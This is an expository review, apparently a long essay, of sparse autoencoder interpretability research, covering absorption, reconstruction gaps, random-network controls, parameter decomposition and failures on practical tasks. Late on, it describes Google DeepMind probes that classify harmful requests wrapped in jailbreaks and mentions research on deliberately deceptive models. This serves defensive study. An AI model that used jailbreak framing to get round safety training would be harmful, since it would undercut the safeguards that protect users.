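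Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by creating 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and placing 20 of the features in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Different runs can cover the same plane with different sets of directions, much as autoencoders can divide the weekday circle into different numbers of latents.

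The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones, so they share a large region rather than a small plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other causes may contribute.

Stability is a poor measure of correctness. Disagreement between seeds shows that at least one of the dictionaries is incomplete or wrong, but they can all be wrong even when they agree. The absorbed dictionary in the derivation has a lower loss than the faithful one, so every run should learn it, whatever the seed. Strong pressure towards sparsity may make different runs agree on the same wrong answer, which would fit the results in the table. The L1 autoencoder is by far the most reproducible and has the least accurate reconstructions, and among the TopK autoencoders, those with a lower L0 have more stable latents.

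### Matryoshka autoencoders

In 2025 Bussmann and colleagues proposed a remedy for absorption named after Russian nesting dolls. A *Matryoshka* autoencoder puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the latents at the start of the list, the next one adds more, and the largest contains them all. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector without help from latents further down the list. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the error term becomes a sum over the chosen sizes:

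$$\sum_{m}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}\|_2^2$$

Suppose the inner dictionary in the parent and child example contains only the parent's latent, and the outer one contains both. On a token with both features, the inner dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent is active, since it misses only the child. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent, the parent's latent is inactive, so the inner dictionary misses both features and its error is 2.

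Absorption now adds 1 to the error and reduces the L1 sum by 0.59, so it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. Under the shrinkage formula, a penalty that large would subtract 0.85 from every activation, so hardly anyone would want to use it.

Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption on Gemma-2-2B than with ordinary autoencoders, and latents that were better for detecting and removing single concepts. Reconstruction was slightly worse at the same sparsity. HierarchicalTopK, a related design in the table above, nests levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes. It gained stability but lost some accuracy.

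Nesting also has a less obvious drawback. The parent's latent responds when it should, but its direction is slightly wrong. This happens because the inner dictionary is deliberately too small, so mixing features that occur together can reduce its error. If the child is present on a fifth of the parent's tokens, as in the experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the inner dictionary's error is lowest when the parent's direction tilts about 13° towards the child's. Its average error on the parent's tokens is then 0.15, compared with 0.20 for the true direction.

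The method also assumes that the general latents, the parents, will be near the start of the list. But the loss favors putting first whichever latents reduce the error most, and these may not be parents. Later designs, such as the one in *Tree SAE* (2026), try to learn the hierarchy itself.

### Do lost parents come back?

Peng and colleagues think much of the trouble comes from dictionaries that are too small and too sparse. Their theory implies that a general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough. Researchers had mostly expected larger dictionaries to keep splitting features into finer ones, so this is the kind of new prediction that Lakatos required of a progressive programme.

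They tested it on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents. In the smallest dictionary for one of the models, a latent for words beginning with "a" activated on between 88% and 100% of the words in each of four groups, such as those beginning with "ab" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent activated on only 24% of the "ab" words and 39% of the "as" words. New latents activated on the missing words instead, and their directions contained part of the direction for "a", as absorption would predict. In much larger dictionaries, a latent for "a" in general reappeared.

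But Peng and colleagues had also raised L0 from 32 in the small dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When they used the higher L0 in the small dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. So the parent was probably missing because L0 was too low, which agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption is more common at low L0. This also helps explain why the two groups drew opposite conclusions about dictionary size.

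Other results support the idea that dictionaries draw on a common set of features. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had close matches in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the directions found by principal component analysis mostly had no overlap and never more than 15%. In the largest dictionary for one model, the researchers found 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. They would not have found these pairs if absorption were complete, because the parent would have been inactive whenever the child was active.

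Still, the latents that persist from a dictionary of 4,096 make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary. The theory also doesn't predict how large the persistent share should be, because its guarantee contains an unspecified constant. And a vector for a whole text may behave differently from a language model's residual stream.

Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies also relies on a limiting assumption, that a child can be strongly present while its parent is faint. In that case, the parent's latent would need a negative activation to compensate for what the child's latent had absorbed, which a ReLU doesn't permit. The assumption therefore rules out the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, in which parent and child have equal strength. Researchers have observed absorption for first letters in Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the two strengths are close enough there for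 it to occur.

### Wrong objective, incomplete objective or no right answer?

The derivation refutes step 3 of the argument as stated, because the sparsest exact code can belong to an unfaithful dictionary. But it doesn't show that sparsity is the wrong thing to train for. On the same artificial data, sparsity worked perfectly when features occurred independently, and Cunningham and colleagues' autoencoder lost its advantage without the penalty. A critic who wants to abandon sparsity needs a replacement, and the studies of absorption don't offer one. Chanin and colleagues hoped that more structured kinds of sparsity would provide a solution.

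The evidence best supports a weaker claim, that sparsity is useful but insufficient. Absorption becomes rarer when researchers allow more active latents or require each nested dictionary to reconstruct the input on its own, and the code stays sparse in both cases. But these fixes add assumptions that the original argument didn't need. The first requires choosing an L0 that is neither too low nor too high, and the second requires choosing which dictionary sizes to nest. Sparsity may therefore yield latents with one meaning only when the other settings suit the way the network's features occur together. This claim is harder to refute than the original because its defenders can always blame a counterexample on one of those settings.

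These failures do not establish that no single correct dictionary exists, because they also happen when there is one. Chanin and colleagues used artificial data with four true directions, and the autoencoder still merged two of them. The 20 features in a plane were also real, but different seeds gave different versions of them. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist. Hu and colleagues suggest that a stable explanation may have to refer to subspaces instead of single latents.

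That suggestion is most convincing for features like the days of the week, which are represented as a circle, because a circle has no preferred set of directions. A linear probe can find a direction for a feature such as "begins with S", and the autoencoders' faults are no reason to doubt that the direction exists.

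## Does reconstructing activations reveal what a network computes?

Even if researchers solved all these problems and trained an autoencoder in which every latent had one meaning, they would know only what the network represents at one layer. They would still have to find out how the network computed that information and how later layers use it. The programme assumes that a good sparse description of activations will reveal these steps. Researchers rarely state this assumption in papers, but Lewis Smith does in the discussion under his post on the strong feature hypothesis. He defines a feature as a direction with a specific function in the model, which implies that any mechanism can be usefully broken down into such directions.

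### The reconstruction gap

Both founding studies tested their autoencoders by inserting the reconstructions into the network and measuring how much worse it predicted text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the resulting rise in loss for nine language models, from 0.080 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.238 for Pythia-6.9B, equivalent to a rise in perplexity of 8% to 27%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one direction seems to cause much of the damage. Letting the first principal component bypass the autoencoder cuts the rise in loss by 44% in that model, but by 11% or less in the other eight.

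It is hard to tell from a rise in loss whether the reconstruction is good. Many researchers therefore compare it with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 when reconstructions replace its residual stream activations and to 12 when zeros replace them. The autoencoder has then recovered 98% of the loss. But zeroing the residual stream removes nearly all of the model's information about the text, so almost any reconstruction scores high by comparison. If zeroing the activations at another site raised the loss only to 2.4, the same 0.2 increase from reconstruction would give a score of 50%. Scores from different sites are therefore not comparable, and the 79% that Bricken and colleagues reported for an MLP layer may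 reflect a better reconstruction than a higher score for a residual stream does.

Gao and colleagues proposed estimating how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one using the reconstructions. Their GPT-4 autoencoder, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss by the usual measure, but GPT-4 with the reconstructions inserted only matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

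The two figures can differ this much because the loss improves very slowly late in training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports part of the training curve of a small language model with a final loss of 2.71. The model had reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training and 2.84 after 27%. The exact conversion between loss and share of training depends on the model and on how long its developers trained it.

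A model trained with 10% of the compute already handles most ordinary text, so a figure of 10% does not mean that the autoencoder captures a tenth of what the network does. Such a model lacks whatever the remaining 90% of the compute added, which probably includes much of what makes a large model worth studying. Researchers seldom report this measure, and Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only Gao's figure and their own, which is for a different method.

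An autoencoder's errors may be no more harmful than their size suggests. Gurnee found in 2024 that these errors raise a model's loss more than random changes of the same length do. But random changes may have been a poor comparison, because changes in most directions have little effect on a network. Two follow-up studies instead compared the errors with changes along the difference between two real activation vectors, and found no such gap.

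### Dark matter

The next step is to find out what the autoencoder misses. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of public autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the error from the activation vector, which splits the error into two parts:

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}=B\mathbf{x}+\text{nonlinear error}$$

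If the dictionary lacks a latent for some feature, the error contains that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A linear map can usually predict this term by estimating the feature's strength from the activation vector. Features that the autoencoder has not yet learned should therefore end up mostly in the linear error, $B\mathbf{x}$.

The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Most of this linear part was not shrinkage, because the predicted error pointed in a rather different direction from the activation vector. Autoencoders with large dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as those with small ones, so one autoencoder's errors could be predicted from another's.

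In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same L0 had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error. If this trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will never eliminate the nonlinear error, which would help explain the floor in Gao and colleagues' scaling formula.

Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These modest differences fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features, but do not show that it contains none. The nonlinear part also matters to the network, because restoring either part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

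The encoder does not seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. A slower search for the best latents, with the same dictionary and L0, reduced unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. The choice of L0 is a more likely cause. The nonlinear error shrinks when more latents are allowed to be active, and these comparisons used an L0 of about 60, well below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend for Gemma-2-2b. A defender of the programme can therefore still attribute the error to the protective belt, although Engels and colleagues suggest looking for alternatives to sparsity.

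One of their results mildly supports the core. If an activation vector is a sum of many nearly perpendicular features, a linear probe should be able to predict its squared length, and in their tests a probe did so almost perfectly.

### Autoencoders for a network that has learned nothing

If latents that people can understand reveal what a network has learned to compute, a network that has learned nothing should have few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random weights. Some random versions kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent input tokens, and others had random embeddings too.

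For 100 latents from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation from example texts. It then used only the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts were ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, as were the reconstruction measures. In a further control, which replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise, the explanations did little better than chance.

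The control suggests why random networks score so well. Even a random embedding gives each token its own fixed vector. A random network alters that vector but does not usually erase it, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for a single token, such as "the". The explanation "the word 'the'" will score very well for that latent.

Superposition can also survive random weights. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

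$$W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\,\mathbf{z},$$

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths and new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random nonlinear layers make their inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

These results clearly count against the score. A high average can't show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned, because the network may have learned nothing. It is less clear that the results count against the method. The autoencoder may have described the random network correctly, since that network's activations do distinguish tokens, and Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open whether autoencoders find more in trained models. But latents that make sense are not enough to show how the network does its task.

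The score also missed that latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens in the trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in the random ones. The gap in scores was larger in the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that explanations for a random one-layer model scored worse than those for a trained one. Karvonen and colleagues also found that autoencoders recover much more from trained chess models than from random ones. None of this affects evidence from interventions, such as making a model write Arabic by activating a latent, because a random network has no such ability to elicit.

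### Latents in the right place that never activate

Another common check compares a latent's decoder direction with the known direction of a feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether latents that pass this check also behave as they should. Bal trained a toy network like that of Elhage and colleagues. The network stored 22 of 32 features in 8 dimensions, and Bal then trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on it. For each feature, he took the latent with the closest direction, presented the feature alone, and recorded whether the latent was active and what happened when he deleted it.

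In a deliberately poor autoencoder, 17 of all 22 matches (77%) had latents with no causal effect, but only one of those 17 had passed the geometric check, which required a cosine of at least 0.90. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it gives 77% as the upper figure for features that passed the check. In a more carefully controlled repeat, the latent never activated for 3 of the 18 features that passed in the poor autoencoder and 2 of the 22 that passed in the good one.

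Both failures in the good autoencoder had a cosine above 0.999, and they had the same cause. The toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions, say $\mathbf{u}$ and $-\mathbf{u}$. The autoencoder learned one latent with the direction $\mathbf{u}$. When the second feature is present, the encoder computes a negative value for the latent and the ReLU sets it to zero, so deleting the latent changes nothing. But the check ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the latent as a match for both features.

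These latents still had some causal effect. When Bal set one to a negative value, which the encoder can never produce, the second feature appeared in the output and few other features changed. A latent that is useless for detecting a feature can therefore still work well for steering towards it.

A check that accounted for the sign would have rejected these matches, so they mostly reflect a fault in the measurement. The audit is also small, with one author and mostly toy models. For a public GPT-2 Small autoencoder, Bal had to lower the threshold to a cosine of 0.5, and even then only 7 of 83 concepts passed, one of which had a latent that never activated. A latent's decoder direction can match a concept even when its encoder doesn't activate it for that concept, and this finding should generalize. Someone who has checked a latent's direction therefore still has to check when it is active.

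### Features of the activations and features of the model

The evidence so far concerns particular autoencoders and scores. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025), an Apollo Research post, Lucius Bushnaq and co-authors object to decomposing a single layer's activations, however well it is done. They argue that this will probably produce *features of the activations*, which describe statistical patterns in the vectors, rather than the *features of the model* that researchers want, which are the units the model's own computations use.

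Some patterns in a network's activations come from the data. Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but treats them as unrelated. The curve will show up in its activations, and an autoencoder will use latents to represent it, even though the network doesn't use it. Real text contains far more regularities than any network could learn.

Other patterns are by-products of the computation. The post uses the example of an MLP that approximates $x^2$, and a version with three neurons is enough to show the difficulty. Let the neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$, and let the next layer multiply them by 1, 2 and 2 and add the results:

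| $x$ | Activations | Output with weights (1, 2, 2) | Output with weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 | 3 |

With next-layer weights (1, 2, 2), the network squares the input, and with (1, 0, 0) it passes the input on unchanged. The two networks differ only in these weights, so their activations are identical, and an autoencoder trained on those activations would learn the same dictionary for both.

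In this small case, anyone can read off the weights. The post then describes an MLP with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each spread over ten neurons. The subspaces for different functions must then overlap, and perhaps only one direction in each matters. Many of the other directions would still look meaningful because they would be active on text related to the same function.

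Commenters replied that researchers can filter out unused features by intervening on them. If changing a feature never affects the output, the network does not use it. This does help, but an intervention can mislead as well, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) showed. Suppose that $\mathbf{v}$ has strength 1 or −1 depending on a person's gender but later layers ignore it, and that they would respond to a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{u}$, which is always zero in this task. A researcher tests the diagonal between the two. Changing its value from that of $-\mathbf{v}$ to that of $\mathbf{v}$ means adding $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$, and the result is

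$$-\mathbf{v}+(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})=\mathbf{u}.$$

The intervention changes the output by switching on a direction that the network never uses for this task. This makes the network seem to use the diagonal to represent gender.

Another reply was that the exact units may not matter. If an autoencoder finds "red square" where the network uses "red" and "square" separately, the researcher still learns that the network represents both. The Apollo group answered that the raw neuron activations also contain everything the network represents. The purpose of a decomposition is to show how the network organises what it represents, and researchers need information about the computation to find that out.

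Transcoders and crosscoders include some of that information, since they cover activations from more than one place. But if an MLP only rotates the curve in the first example, a transcoder can predict the rotated curve with the same irrelevant latents. The Apollo group accepts this and agrees that its examples are not conclusive. The examples prove that activations at one layer can't identify the model's features in general, but toy examples can't establish how often autoencoders go wrong in this way in real language models.

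### Splitting the weights

The same researchers had been working on parameter decomposition, the rival approach that Sharkey favours. It splits a network's weights into components so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version, which also required each component to be as simple as possible.

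This version needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for practical use. Later in 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, reduced the compute enough for the method to work on slightly larger models. The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, *adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), was the first to cover a full language model. Its contributors include Bart Bussmann, who led the work on BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders.

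VPD splits each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent measures how much of direction $\mathbf{v}_c$ the incoming vector contains and outputs that much of direction $\mathbf{u}_c$. A remainder term, which training keeps small, makes the sum exact.

The matrix alone does not determine the split. Take the three directions $\mathbf{a}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ from the earlier example, 120° apart in two dimensions. Then

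$$\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}+\mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^{\top}+\mathbf{c}\mathbf{c}^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix},$$

but this matrix is also the sum of two subcomponents, one for each coordinate. If the network holds three features in superposition, the split into three may be the better description, so VPD allows more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

VPD chooses between splits based on which subcomponents are necessary for each input. A second network assigns every subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each token, and the subcomponent is multiplied by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. An essential subcomponent, with $g_c=1$, is therefore unchanged, while one with $g_c=0$ can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1. The system is trained to keep the importances small and the output nearly the same for every permitted choice of $m_c$.

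VPD requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is deleted. Testing only the deletion of all of them together would be easier, but it could miss subcomponents that the network is using. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel, deleting both changes nothing. Deleting only one does change the output, so VPD has to count both as important. Since it can't try every combination, it samples some at random, as the 2025 method did, and searches for others that change the output most.

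Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use overall, and 205 on an average token. They also used the decomposition to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons, and found subcomponents that span several attention heads.

VPD still leaves a reconstruction gap. With random values of $m_c$, its model matched one trained with 27% of the original compute. But those values leave many unimportant subcomponents partly switched on, so a short explanation would have to leave out much of what produced that result. Keeping only subcomponents above an importance threshold gave 8–12%, about the same as the 10% for GPT-4. These figures don't show which method is better, because VPD replaces nearly the whole of a tiny network, while Gao and colleagues replaced one layer of a far larger one.

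VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way at the same sparsity. Most of that advantage came from the training objective, since it disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on matched objectives. The decomposition withstood about 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations but failed badly after 160. The researchers do not consider complete resistance desirable, but they have not settled how much is enough.

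Parameter decomposition keeps more of the autoencoder programme's core than its criticism of activations might suggest:

| Commitment | In parameter decomposition |
|---|---|
| Features are directions, and activation vectors are sums of them | Weakened: each subcomponent reads and writes one direction, but nothing requires activations to be sparse sums |
| Networks represent more features than they have dimensions | Kept, through the extra subcomponents |
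| Sparsity leads to units with one meaning | Kept, but for weights |
| There is one true list | Kept as an aim, now for mechanisms |
| A sparse reconstruction of activations reveals the computation | Dropped |

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, much as Bricken and colleagues had assumed that features are sparse. They also ran into an old problem when some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming vector pointed along $\mathbf{v}_c$ or against it, so they added a penalty on subcomponents that are needed too often. They concede in a footnote that one would first have to accept that true mechanisms exist in realistic networks.

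Researchers also can't tell from the weights alone what a subcomponent is about. A commenter on the Apollo post pointed out that identical weights could be safe on one kind of data and unsafe on another. Researchers still have to label subcomponents partly from the text that activates them, and Heap and colleagues' comparison with random networks would be a useful check on those labels too.

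## What did the failures on practical tasks show, and where does the blame fall?

A partial or slightly wrong account of a network can still be useful. Early in 2025, three research groups tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for tasks outside interpretability: classifying texts, making a model write about a given subject, and recognising harmful requests. Simpler methods did better on all three tasks.

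None of the core commitments implies that the autoencoders should have outperformed other methods. To predict success on a task, researchers must also assume that understanding helps in practice, and make several more specific assumptions. Each failure therefore raises Duhem's problem again, and it matters which of these assumptions the experiment could have shown to be false.

### 113 classification tasks

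In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on the texts and trained classifiers on its activation vectors at the last token. The baselines were five standard methods, including logistic regression (a linear probe). For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on those latents alone.

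They hoped that the latents would help when the training data were poor. That prediction needs four premises:

1. The network represents the concept, or the simpler concepts it consists of, as directions.
2. The dictionary contains latents for those directions.
3. Each of these latents is active when its concept is present and inactive otherwise.
4. A classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn an accidental pattern than one that can use the whole activation vector.

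Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They did this with and without autoencoder probes among the candidates. With up to 1,024 training examples, an autoencoder probe was the best candidate on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered average performance on new data. The probes brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, or varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. In direct comparisons, logistic regression did better on average than a single autoencoder probe when the researchers flipped up to half the training labels, and also when they tested on texts of a different kind from the training texts.

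One task was to recognise the phrase "living room" in a sentence. A single latent scored 0.99. This score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent's score fell to 0.64. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one, although its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't specify a language. The latent may have missed part of the network's concept, as in absorption. Or the network may have a separate feature for the English phrase, in which case the latent is accurate and its description is too broad.

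In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for latents, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the highest activations, the share of datasets on which the autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines in that comparison used only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%.

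Kantamneni and colleagues tried eight autoencoder designs, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka, and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. In a post about the paper, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about. That would weaken the case for the revisions of 2024, since researchers had chosen among penalties and activation rules mainly by reconstruction error.

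The experiment gives no reason to doubt the first premise. Logistic regression can succeed only if the answer is readable along some direction in activation space, so its success is evidence for linear readability. But it is not strong evidence about the network's own features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of claims about a feature, because a probe can pick up information that the network never uses.

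The other three premises are harder to separate. The French sentences are evidence against the third in one case. The fourth is a claim about statistics, and Kantamneni and colleagues admit that even the network's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering, which here means making a model bring the concept into its answer whatever the user asked. The tests used two Gemma 2 models, two layers in each, and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from a public list of automatically generated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept was supposed to have its own latent. For each concept, the methods that learn from examples received 144 texts, half of which contained it.

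Another language model scored each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. The table gives averages over both steered models.

| Method | Detection (guessing gives 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
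|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, another light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
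| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is the simplest of these methods. It takes the average activation vector for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

For a latent to steer well, the following all have to be true:

1. Adding the right direction to the activation vector makes the model express the concept.
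2. The dictionary contains that direction.
3. The published description leads the user to the right latent.
4. The model can tolerate a change large enough to alter its subject and still write fluently and follow the instruction.

Judging by the detection results, the descriptions were mostly to blame. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about nine tenths of the gap to the best method. The dictionaries therefore usually contained a latent that could detect the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised Italian places with a score of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". However, a method that only counted words scored 0.914 in AxBench, so a latent could do well on the AxBench texts by responding to typical vocabulary.

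Choosing latents with labelled examples did not improve steering. Bad descriptions of the latents can't alone explain that result, unless this method selected latents that are good at detecting a concept but poor at causing it. That is quite possible, because the linear probe was among the best methods for detection but did worse than the latents at steering. Yao and colleagues explained that detecting a concept and steering towards it need different vectors.

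Linear methods clearly performed best at detection. The evidence on steering is mixed. Most methods that add a single vector scored below 0.25, far behind prompting and fine-tuning, and difference in means beat the latents by only a modest margin. But ReFT-r1, which also adds a single vector, was competitive with prompting on the smaller model. This suggests that a single direction can steer a model reasonably well if it is trained for that purpose, which autoencoder directions are not.

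### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a safety task in which a classifier had to tell whether a request was harmful, even if the user had added a jailbreak (text meant to get round a model's safety training). They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks absent from training. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a harmful instruction.

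The researchers had expected latents to work well for this detection task because harmful intent seemed to be a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. If the network represents each concept as a direction, a good dictionary should have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. A probe restricted to a few latents would then use these concepts rather than accidental details of the training prompts, so it should work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe.

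The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training prompts and did well on other prompts of the same kind, but did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Smith and colleagues call the difference distinct in their summary, but in their detailed results they describe only a small gap once a probe has five or more latents.

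Two more experiments help locate the fault. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, so part of the problem was the choice of training data, which belongs to the protective belt. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the real activations. This probe could use every latent at once, but it also did worse on the new prompts. The reconstructions had therefore lost some of the relevant information, so the restriction to a few latents was not the only problem.

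The failures on practical tasks did not show whether the network has a concept of harmful intent for a sparse autoencoder to find. If it does, the autoencoder's dictionary lacks it or represents it badly. If it doesn't, the linear probe may be combining many separate concepts, and the autoencoder could be working as intended.

In the same report, Smith and colleagues explain why latents can look clearer in published averages than in use. Suppose a dictionary has 9,900 clear latents, each active on 0.1% of tokens, and 100 unclear ones, each active on 10%. A researcher who samples latents at random will find about 99% of them clear. But an average token activates about ten clear latents and ten unclear ones, so about half of the active latents a user sees are unclear. Smith and colleagues recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

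After this project the team lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. Besides the results on harmful requests, they cited the two studies above, a failed attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, defects such as absorption, and the shortage of convincing successes. Where latents had beaten good baselines, as in stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns), the tasks seemed rather contrived to them. They speculated that the field had over-invested in the method, and doubted that transcoders or crosscoders would change the situation soon. They turned to comparing related models, and to studying models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive and models that reason at length before answering. They said that the method was not useless and would stay among their tools. Researchers at the company released Gemma Scope 2 later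 that year.

### Can better descriptions rescue steering?

Wu and colleagues had partly blamed the automatic descriptions, which often concern single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball". For each latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag this share best predicted. They discarded rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs, and used the latents in those pairs to steer Gemma 2 9B.

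With tags from several of the forums, the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their original descriptions did about as badly as before, so the improvement did not come from a more favourable set-up. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent. Wu and colleagues report choosing one for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen thought AxBench had used the same strength for all latents.

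The claim in the paper's full title that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines" needs some qualification. LoRA was the weakest fine-tuning method in AxBench, and its score comes from AxBench's concepts rather than the new tags. Prompting also improved with the new tags, perhaps because "baseball" is an easier subject than a typical automatic description, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason.

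How the latents are selected also matters. AxBench starts from a concept and requires a latent for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start from all the latents and keep those that match some tag unusually well. They show that some latents steer well and that a better procedure can find them, but someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept may still find no suitable latent.

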